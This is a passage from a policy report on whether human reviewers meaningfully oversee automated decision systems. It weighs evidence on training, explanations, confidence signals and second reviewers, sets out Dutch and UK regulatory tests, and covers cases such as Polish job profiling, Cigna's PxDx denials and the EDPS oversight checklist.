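A form whose only question about overrides is whether a person can make them collects none of the three. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, the office could answer "yes" if its caseworkers wrongly rejected 1% of the correct ones and total errors fell from 20 to about 18. It could also answer "yes" if they wrongly rejected 3% and total errors nearly doubled.

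## Whether training, explanations and interface design help reviewers

If the benefits office's caseworkers miss too many wrong refusals, the office can train them, add explanations or confidence scores to the screen, have them decide before seeing the recommendation, or give each file to a second reviewer. An organisation can list any of these as mitigation in an impact assessment. In the previous section's terms, a remedy reduces errors if it raises the detection rate without adding too many wrongful overrides.

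Regulators have become more sceptical about oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists assumptions that the EDPS considers mistaken, several of which concern these remedies. They include the ideas that automation does not influence human judgement, that operators know what to do, that explanations improve oversight, that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, and that humans and machines work better together.

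The EDPS also warns against using reviewers to make up for a defective system. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. The EDPS still recommends training, explanations and confidence scores, but says they need careful design and evidence.

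### Training and warnings

Training should teach reviewers when to doubt a system. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests giving users simple summaries of how a system is likely to perform, because a benchmark score means little to most people. The EDPS cites the Basque Country as an example of what can happen without training. Judges and police officers there reportedly struggled to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence, and some followed its scores uncritically.

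But trained people follow wrong advice too. In the Pakistani trial from the previous section, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all the doctors had taken a course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, and those given flawed suggestions still scored lower than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have narrowed a larger gap, but it didn't close it.

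Short warnings have better experimental support, but on a different task. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which warnings made AI's political arguments less persuasive. The reductions ranged from about 1.8 to 3.5 points on the study's scales, and the effect of one warning narrowly missed statistical significance.

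Reviewing is harder than resisting persuasion, because a reviewer also has to accept good advice. In the previous section's example, review left 37 errors in 1,000 cases. If a warning made the caseworkers more vigilant, raising the detection rate from 60% to 70% and the wrongful override rate from 3% to 5%, they would miss 6 errors and create 49. The total would rise to 55, making the office's decisions less accurate.

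Forensic psychology offers another reason for caution. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025), an article on bias in mental health assessments for courts, concludes that self-awareness is not enough and that experts need structured, external safeguards.

Having reviewers practice with real failures looks more promising than lecturing them about bias. The EDPS cites research showing that direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias. Caseworkers at the benefits office could spend a morning working through old files that the software got wrong.

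### Explanations

An explanation should let the reviewer check the system's reasoning and spot the faulty step, but whether it does depends on how much effort the checking takes. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier research, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A payslip displayed next to the income figure would meet that condition because a caseworker can compare the two at a glance, while three paragraphs on how the software weighed the applicant's circumstances probably would not.

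Spelling corrections and short routes through a network are also easy to check. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports experiments on these tasks with 264 and 210 participants. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, and partial explanations, which left some of the work to the user, reduced it less.

The largest recent test with professionals gave a mixed result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning.

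Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy. The next table shows how often radiologists adopted the AI's diagnosis when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

| Format of advice | Radiologists who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 30.6% |
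| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 80.0% |

Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors holds only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. Part of the overall gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The format still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for this, but it had no significant effect in the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong.

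The list backfired, although doctors often draw up such lists to keep an open mind. The researchers suggest that radiologists stopped considering other options because the five named ones looked complete. A benefits system that displayed five possible grounds for refusal might similarly lead a caseworker to choose among them without asking whether the applicant qualifies.

Visual explanations have limits too. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students read X-rays with AI feedback that included heatmaps, which colour the areas that influenced the AI. The feedback helped on average, but when the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.3% among radiographers and 9.6% among students. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on over-reliance. When the AI's label was wrong and came without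 an explanation, tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and online participants 76% of the time.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score should direct the reviewer's attention to the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a score with 72 doctors who had AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of these recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. The ratings came from three language models of different families.

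Doctors with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is direct evidence that an interface can help trained professionals who face flawed advice. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which helped. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than natural ones. If all the models misread the same kind of handwritten payslip, the light could be green for a wrong refusal.

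Relying on a system's own confidence is riskier still, because the system may be confidently wrong. Even a score that correctly identifies risky cases helps only if the reviewer can resolve them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, so low confidence was a useful warning. But on those 76, people working alone were right only 19% of the time. Showing them the AI's two best answers raised this to 25%, not a significant gain. On the questions the AI had right, the same help raised accuracy by 17 points.

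*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which expressions of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

If a caseworker records a decision before seeing the software's recommendation, the recommendation cannot anchor that first judgement. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

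Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. Their three designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants disliked the designs, according to Communications of the ACM, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. An office's reviewers may include such people.

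Hiding the advice until someone asks for it may not help either. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. The effect appeared whether participants had to request the advice or saw it automatically. A caseworker who is unwilling to say "I don't know" is less likely to ask the applicant for a missing document.

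Asking reviewers to decide before they see the software's advice can also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a view, but made little difference afterwards. However, the EDPS notes that asking for a prior decision makes automation bias easier to detect, because the office can see from the record how often caseworkers changed their minds to agree with the software.

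### Helping people judge AI answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two other kinds of help. In both studies, participants gave their own view first and then judged answers from a language model that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told participants that the model was usually, but not always, correct. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so most participants knew little about the subjects.

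In the first study, 192 online participants answered four questions each and could question the model freely. Half of them first read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer. Across both groups, accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but participants would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Those who read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant.

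In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that the arguments did help when the model was wrong. Many participants who avoided the model's mistakes had noticed contradictions in its output. A caseworker cannot check for contradictions when software only displays a recommendation, and this check would not reveal mistakes that are consistent.

Participants in the second study had more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes after reading the model's answer. Half also received a list of research questions written by the model, such as what a particular Lojban word means. The list didn't help. Participants who had it got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

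Participants became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in the group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A caseworker who opens a file to check whether a refusal is justified may likewise stop after finding something that supports it.

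The researchers also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment and concluded that its participants had probably done well because they had information the model lacked. Caseworkers may have the same advantage if they can telephone an applicant or recognise a local employer's payslips. An office could gain more from protecting this source of information than from using the software to help check its own output.

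### A second reviewer

Organisations can add a second reviewer to catch errors the first one misses. The EDPS calls this the four-eyes principle and describes two versions. In the sequential version, the second person checks the first person's decision. In the parallel version, each person decides without knowing the other's answer, so neither decision influences the other. The EDPS gives no figure for how many more errors a second reviewer catches.

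The effect depends heavily on how disagreements between the two reviewers are resolved. The table compares different rules for doing this on the same 1,000 recommendations, assuming each reviewer has the original rates of 60% and 3% and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| One reviewer | 8 | 29 | 37 |
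| Two reviewers, either can override | 3 | 58 | 61 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 13 | 1 | 14 |

Requiring agreement gives the fewest errors overall, but it leaves 13 eligible people without their benefit, compared with three if either reviewer can override. An office that considers wrongful refusals much worse than wrongful payments might therefore let either reviewer override, even though that rule produces the most errors in total. If the office writes only "two people review each case" on the form, readers cannot tell which rule it uses.

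Real reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent. They see the same recommendation, find the same cases hard and work for the same employer. The EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A second reviewer from the same office may share those priorities. The extra review also takes time. If six caseworkers have 13.5 minutes per refusal, requiring two of them to read every file would leave each reader less than seven minutes per file.

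### What the law can demand of awareness

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat this as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They argue that because the Act requires oversight to be effective, it should be read as requiring providers to take measures that make the bias less likely and to check that those measures work.

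Making reviewers aware of automation bias has a limited effect, because tiredness, workload and screen layout also cause it. A lighter caseload might reduce the bias without raising awareness, so Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act unnecessarily limits the remedies by referring only to awareness. They also see a risk of overcorrection, because the Act does not mention algorithm aversion and a provider could comply by encouraging reviewers to override too often. The extra mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected.

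The Act names only the provider in this duty, although the deployer controls several of the causes. Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 14 together with the deployer's duties in Article 26 and conclude that deployers plausibly share the duty for whatever they control. On that reading, the software supplier would be responsible for a misleading green light and the benefits office for an excessive caseload.

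Compliance would be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and no one can tell from one wrong approval whether a caseworker deferred to the software or made an ordinary mistake. Re-creating the working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. People also sometimes disagree about the right answer. Suppose a hiring system selects four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which fails a provider's 80% fairness threshold, but an overseer might still judge the process fair. A court would struggle to tell whether the overseer was biased towards the system or had exercised judgement.

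Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. A log showing that caseworkers approved a refusal every eighteen seconds would be more persuasive than a signed statement that they knew about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also want technical standards to refer to the current state of research, so that providers have to update their measures as the evidence changes.

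### Which remedies have the best evidence

The ranking below reflects how well studies support each remedy for helping reviewers deal with wrong output. A low-ranked remedy has weak evidence behind it but may still work.

| Rank | Remedy | State of the evidence | Easiest thing to put on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confidence signals from other models | One positive randomised trial with doctors, using planted errors | A description of the signal |
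| 2 | Deciding first | Positive early experiments, then a failure in psychiatry | A screenshot of the workflow |
| 3 | Explanations | Helpful when easy to check, harmful in some formats | A sample explanation |
| 4 | Training and warnings | No untrained comparison group in the doctors' trial; warnings tested on persuasion | An attendance list |
| 5 | A second reviewer | A plausible mechanism, but no measured effect from the EDPS | Two names on each file |

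Official templates and the rules behind them tend to favour training. Canada's directive sets training requirements by impact level, the American memorandum requires training for operators, and Australia's tool includes a question about it. The AI Act calls for both awareness and training. None requires reviewers to decide first or calls for a tested confidence signal. The AI Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification.

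Ease of documentation is a plausible reason for this preference. An attendance list is much easier to produce than a trial, and it looks the same whether caseworkers sat through a twenty-minute slide show or spent a day finding mistakes in old files. Another reason is probably that an office can train its staff whatever software it uses, while a new confidence signal may have to come from the supplier.

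## Whether reviewers in deployed systems have time and authority to disagree

Training and a clearer screen do little for a caseworker who has eighteen seconds per file or expects trouble for rejecting a recommendation. Data protection law partly accounts for this through the test of meaningful human involvement. Regulators ask whether a person really influenced the decision or only confirmed the system's output, and use the answer to decide whether the law's limits on solely automated decisions apply. The Dutch and British regulators have both explained what the test requires, and evidence from working systems suggests that some organisations fail it while believing they pass.

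### The Dutch and British tests

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, issued its guidance on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance calls for manageable workloads, genuine authority to override, and monitoring that includes override rates. The authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), explains the reasons for these demands. In August 2025, the authority restated the main demands in a letter to the Dutch tax office, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025).

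The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its version on 31 March 2026 in a consultation draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ADM stands for automated decision-making. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says that the ICO will withdraw the previous version only when it has finalised the new one.

The table compares what the two regulators expect of a reviewer. The Dutch column combines the consultation draft with the August letter.

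| | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | ICO draft |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can overrule the system, does so when necessary, and is not punished for a mistake | Can influence the outcome and has the discretion and authority to alter the decision |
| Competence | Is able to make the decision and understands in outline how the system reached its output | Has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks |
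| Information | Has all the relevant data, including facts the system did not use | Takes into account the data and factors on which the decision was based |
| Time | Has enough for the decision in question, with no fixed figure | Not mentioned |

The UK and Dutch drafts differ on what information a reviewer should consider, and this could decide a case. The Dutch draft gives the example of an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected, which an algorithm may misread. A caseworker who looks at the empty field has arguably considered the data behind the recommendation, as the UK draft calls for. The Dutch authority would also want to know whether the caseworker could contact the applicant and take the applicant's explanation into account.

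The Dutch authority says that no single review time would suit every decision, but that less time makes the review less meaningful. In its letter to the tax office, it says that a decision may still legally count as solely automated if time pressure or an unclear system hampers the employee. The UK draft has no separate requirement on time. An office would have to conclude for itself that a caseworker with eighteen seconds could hardly take the relevant data into account.

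The UK draft is stricter about coverage. A person must apply the criteria to every decision before the organisation acts on it, and the organisation should record how. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. By that standard, the random spot checks on Canada's Employment Insurance claims would count only for the claims that someone checked. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement.

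ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this involvement from "human intervention", which means reviewing a solely automated decision when the person affected asks. The Dutch authority uses "intervention" for both, so a form that promises "human intervention" should specify whether the reviewer acts before the decision or after a complaint.

### What follows from failing the test

Suppose the benefits office records every refusal as a caseworker's decision, but a regulator concludes that the caseworkers only confirmed the software's output. The refusals then count in law as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked on each one.

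The EU forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, rest on the person's explicit consent, or have a basis in law with suitable safeguards. The Dutch authority notes that the first two exceptions usually don't apply to the tax office because it is a public body. The same is probably true of a Dutch benefits office, so its refusals could be unlawful without an adequate legal basis.

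The consequences in the UK are now milder. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted the general ban, and *Recruitment Rewired* (Carter, 2026) dates the new rules to 5 February 2026. An organisation may now make solely automated decisions on most of the usual legal grounds, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive information such as health data. But it must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a human review it on request. An organisation that mistakes rubber-stamping for human review will not have set up these safeguards.

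There is a case for the British approach, because an applicant whose refusal is openly automated has a right to have a person look at it. If the refusal carries a caseworker's name, the applicant may never learn that nobody read the file. But the applicant has to ask for the review, and a review before the letter goes out would also protect people who never ask. The EDPS regards supervision of the running system as the most consequential kind of oversight because the operator can still step in before the output takes effect.

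London's councils have to choose between these approaches. The law firm Shoosmiths wrote a legal guide for them, *Humans in the lead* (2026), which states the law as of 1 January 2026. The guide makes few formal recommendations, but says that human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent" and that organisations have an active duty to train reviewers and assess the quality of their work. It adds that a flawed review might technically satisfy the rule on automated decisions and still breach the wider duty of accountability.

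Shoosmiths also points out that councils used to design human review into their processes partly to avoid the ban, and that the new Act removes this incentive for many decisions. *Humans in the Lead*, an introduction to the guide by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), asks for more than the law does. Its principle is that a human must always be able to control the process, explain what happened and respond to residents. That would let a council automate a decision fully, provided someone stays in charge of the system.

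Shoosmiths lists the controls that counted in an organisation's favour in a recent Austrian ruling. They included training advisers to make independent assessments, routinely scrutinising results, keeping records, and discussing the outcome with the person concerned, which would be hard to do in eighteen seconds.

### Human review in the Dutch tax office and British recruitment

The Dutch authority's letter shows that an organisation may know little about its own reviewers. The tax office was using more than 100 tools to select tax returns or people for closer attention. It reported human intervention for more than three quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and it did not know whether there was any for the small remainder.

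The authority did not accept "human intervention" as an answer and told the tax office to investigate whether the intervention was meaningful and to submit a plan by 1 December 2025. The law may not require human involvement at all where a selection has no significant effect on anyone. The tax office had completed a data protection assessment for fewer than 10% of the tools and had not carried out the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for any of them.

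*Recruitment rewired* (2026), by the UK regulator, the ICO, looks more closely at what reviewers do in recruitment. It draws on evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many used tools that score candidates on written answers, psychometric tests or video interviews. Most of these employers thought the tools only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager saw the scores and chose who went through to the next stage.

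The ICO reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that it frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager is trained to review every candidate but concentrates on those marked green, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated.

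So a single process can pass the test for one candidate and fail it for another, and the people who most need a review are the least likely to get one. Only someone who reads the red applications can discover that the software has wrongly marked a good candidate red. The benefits office would have the same problem if its caseworkers studied the software's recommended approvals and skimmed its recommended refusals.

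The volume of applications explains much of this. ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At three minutes each, reading them all would take one person 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks of full-time work. Employers buy the tools to avoid that work, and the ICO found that the tension between efficiency and human involvement was greatest when employers rejected applicants.

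These findings are limited because the employers volunteered and the regulator did not audit them, report how many failed the test, or examine whether anyone was harmed. Volunteers may well be more careful than other employers, in which case the problem is worse elsewhere, but the study cannot show that. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that 16 companies had acted on the regulator's recommendations, but this does not establish whether their managers now read the red applications.

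The ICO lets employers comply either by having a person properly consider every candidate or by accepting that the decisions are automated and providing the required safeguards. The second may be the more honest choice for an employer with 10,000 applicants.

### Poland, Cigna and Allegheny County

Three better-known systems show how differently human review can turn out.

Poland's employment offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles in 2014, and the profile determined what help a person could get. Software calculated the profile from an interview, and the clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported in 2015 that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. It attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

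In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling scheme because the rules on what data it used were in a ministerial regulation when they should have been in a statute. The ruling did not depend on whether the clerks' review was adequate. The government ended the profiling the following year.

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether it covered the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, a company doctor signed the denial. Citing internal company records, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

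A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors approved denials in batches of 50, so they may not have looked at individual claims at all, even though the average was 1.2 seconds per claim. Cigna disputed the account and said that PxDx was simple sorting technology that sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests. Although patients could still receive the bill, Cigna said that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment.

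Patients sued in California in 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the patients' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish how long the doctors spent. The 1.2-second figure still rests on the journalists' reading of the company's records.

The encouraging case is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault fed some wrong inputs into the model, so some of the scores screeners saw were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues compared these scores with the ones the model should have produced, and reported in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow a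 score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

Unlike a doctor signing a batch of claims, the screeners could compare the score with the report they had heard or read and with the family's records. This fits the Dutch authority's emphasis on information beyond what the system used. The screeners also had some authority to disagree with the score. The default for the highest scores was to investigate, but a supervisor could approve an exception.

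A later study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) covered four years of decisions in the same county. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9%. The Associated Press reported that screeners had disagreed with the score about a third of the time. The county called the research hypothetical because it never intended the tool to decide alone.

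Neither study proves that the screeners protected children better. A correctly calculated score is only an estimate of risk, and a smaller racial gap could come from good corrections or from new mistakes that balanced out. But the fault let researchers check whether staff were disagreeing in the right cases, which the Polish and Cigna records do not allow.

### What an override rate can show

People disagreed with the system in 0.58% of cases in Poland and about a third in Allegheny County, but these rates alone are not enough to rank the two systems. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the override rate only as a starting point for further investigation. The British regulator took a similar view. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), decisions could count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and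 also could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its output.

The reason is that an override rate mixes two different things. With *e*, *d* and *f* standing, as before, for the system's error rate, the reviewers' detection rate and their wrongful override rate:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The first term counts mistakes reviewers caught, and the second counts correct outputs they overrode. Many combinations of the three rates give the same total. In the table, four hypothetical offices each review 1,000 recommended refusals.

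| Office | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Correct ones rejected | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| B | 100 | 8 | 2 | 1% | 94 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 20 |
| D | 20 | 12 | 88 | 10% | 96 |

Offices A and B would report the same 1% rate. In A, the software is accurate and the caseworkers catch nearly all of its mistakes. In B, the software is poor and the caseworkers miss 92 of its 100 mistakes. A regulator suspicious of low rates would investigate both offices, and one reassured by high rates would pass D, which has the most errors.

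To tell office A from office B, someone has to decide the same cases again without seeing the software's recommendation or the first caseworker's decision. The cases the caseworkers approved matter most. If a second team re-decided 100 randomly chosen approved refusals, it would expect to find about nine wrong ones in office B and probably none in office A. At 13.5 minutes per file, this would take one person a few days.

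The second team can make mistakes too. Some benefit rules also allow two reasonable answers, so a disagreement doesn't always mean that the first caseworker was wrong. Even so, a gap between nine disagreements in 100 and none would be hard to explain by these problems alone.

Poland's 0.58% is therefore weak evidence by itself, because a very accurate system could produce the same figure, however unlikely that accuracy may seem for software that sorted people from a short interview. The case is persuasive because the clerks themselves explained why they did not change the profiles.

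A change in the override rate can be more informative than its level. If the benefits office's rate fell from 6% to 1% over a year while the software stayed the same, either the applications had become easier or the caseworkers had stopped checking. If the software had been updated too, the fall would be much harder to interpret.

### Pressures that discourage disagreement

The Dutch draft warns that reviewers with daily targets may not have, or take, enough time for each decision. It cites research by Ben Wagner on people who moderated posts that an algorithm had flagged on a large social network. The moderators were badly paid and typically had only a few seconds per post. Wagner concluded that they were there partly to give the impression of human agency where there was very little.

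A target that looks neutral can also favour agreement with the software. Suppose a caseworker must finish 33 files a day. Confirming a refusal takes ten minutes, but overturning one takes 25 because the caseworker has to recalculate the benefit and write a new letter. Each override takes 15 minutes longer, enough time for one and a half confirmations, so agreeing with the software makes the target easier to meet even if nobody has told the caseworker to agree.

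Requiring reviewers to justify an override also makes disagreeing more work, as the extra step did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. In a workplace, reviewers also worry about having to defend the decision. In an example from the Dutch draft, a recruiter interviews a candidate and doubts their leadership, but sees that the software has given the candidate a nine. The software's score is easier to defend to a manager than the recruiter's impression.

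Written reasons still help applicants appeal and help the office find out what the software gets wrong. The Dutch authority's training advice suggests a fairer arrangement, in which reviewers should be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting one.

The best field evidence is for fear of blame, and it again comes from Poland. The Dutch draft draws on a 2022 study by Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska. Employment office staff had a working override function and permission to use it, but their handbook stated that the system recorded any change they made. An adviser from the pilot recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". The draft's main text says staff rarely overrode the system because they feared punishment, while a footnote says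 only that the trainer's warning was part of the cause.

Reviewers can also be blamed for faults they could not have prevented. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that respondents to the Dutch consultation asked how an organisation could keep responsibility for the whole decision process from falling on the reviewer. Under the draft, the organisation keeps that responsibility. If the software misreads every handwritten payslip and a caseworker misses one of the errors, the office should ask why it bought or kept such software before disciplining the caseworker.

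Reviewers still need to be checked even if they are protected from blame. The Dutch authority wants organisations to assess the quality of the review and says that wrong decisions may have consequences for the person who made them. It also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to challenge the system openly. If an office tracks overrides by each caseworker to prove that caseworkers are free to disagree, they could therefore override the system less often.

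Reviewers' freedom to disagree with the software depends largely on which decisions their office checks. In Poland, clerks might have to explain changing a profile, but not leaving a wrong one unchanged. If the benefits office drew its quality checks at random from all caseworkers' decisions, a wrongly confirmed refusal would be as likely to be checked as a wrongly overturned one, so agreeing with the software would no longer be the safe choice.

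## How oversight can be measured and who checks the answers

An office can also count the mistakes its caseworkers miss by re-deciding a random sample of their files. Few impact assessment templates call for this. The closest are two documents from 2026, a checklist from the EDPS and a template that Gaube and colleagues developed from a 2025 research seminar. An organisation can complete either one without showing the results to anyone, so their usefulness depends largely on who checks the answers.

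### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The table applies the checklist's main measurements to the benefits office.

| Item | What the benefits office would record |
|---|---|
| Error detection rate | The share of wrong refusals that caseworkers catch |
| Override frequency | How often caseworkers change a recommendation, with an analysis of the overrides |
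| Workload quota | The maximum number of files per caseworker per shift |
| Reaction time | How long caseworkers take to respond, on average |
| Injected anomalies | Caseworkers' accuracy and speed on errors that the office has planted |
| Log sampling | An audit of a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%, including both grants and refusals |
| Practice without the system | How well caseworkers decide when they see no recommendation |

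The workload quota covers reviewers' time, which the other templates leave out. The EDPS also wants reviewers to have no other tasks while they review, to get breaks after demanding decisions, and to be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

Caseworkers who practice without the system stay able to decide claims themselves, and their results give the office a baseline. If they decide 90% of test files correctly on their own but only 85% when they see the system's recommendation, the system is making their decisions worse.

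But the checklist has no pass marks. An office could set a quota of 1,500 files a shift, or eighteen seconds each, and still tick the box on workload. The EDPS describes the checklist as a way to find gaps and improve, not as "a formal compliance assessment tool". The items on workload, planted errors and log sampling apply only where operators have the authority to suspend the system or disregard its decisions, so an office that never gave its caseworkers that authority could skip them.

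The EDPS says that an organisation should not put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, until the organisation has dealt with the risks. Suppose 40 of the benefits software's 200 daily refusals are wrong. Caseworkers who catch 60% of these errors would correct 24 a day and miss 16. On the EDPS's view, the office should fix the software first rather than rely on caseworkers to catch its errors.

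The regulator does not define "frequent", and the rule could discourage overrides. A manager who has just paid for the software may not want a high override frequency on file, and caseworkers will notice. The office can avoid this problem by measuring the software's error rate before launch, in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to override. Staff would decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendations, and the office would then compare the two.

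### The Dagstuhl template

Gaube and colleagues wrote their template after a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Its task part covers the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. Its oversight part covers whoever watches that work, in three layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic overseers look for patterns over weeks or months and have the system retrained or redesigned. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts.

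In the worked example on hiring, applicants record video answers to interview questions. One part of the system transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and those errors can lower the score.

| Layer | Overseer | What the overseer watches | What the overseer can do |
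|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality, accents and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Benchmarks and differences in scores between groups | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Reports of possible unfairness | Stop the scoring and propose a fix |

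Suppose an applicant with a cheap microphone scores 35%. The hiring manager sees a warning that the transcript is unreliable, so they watch the video and ignore the score. If scores for all non-native speakers have been falling since spring, the technician could see that on a dashboard but would not know what any particular applicant had actually said.

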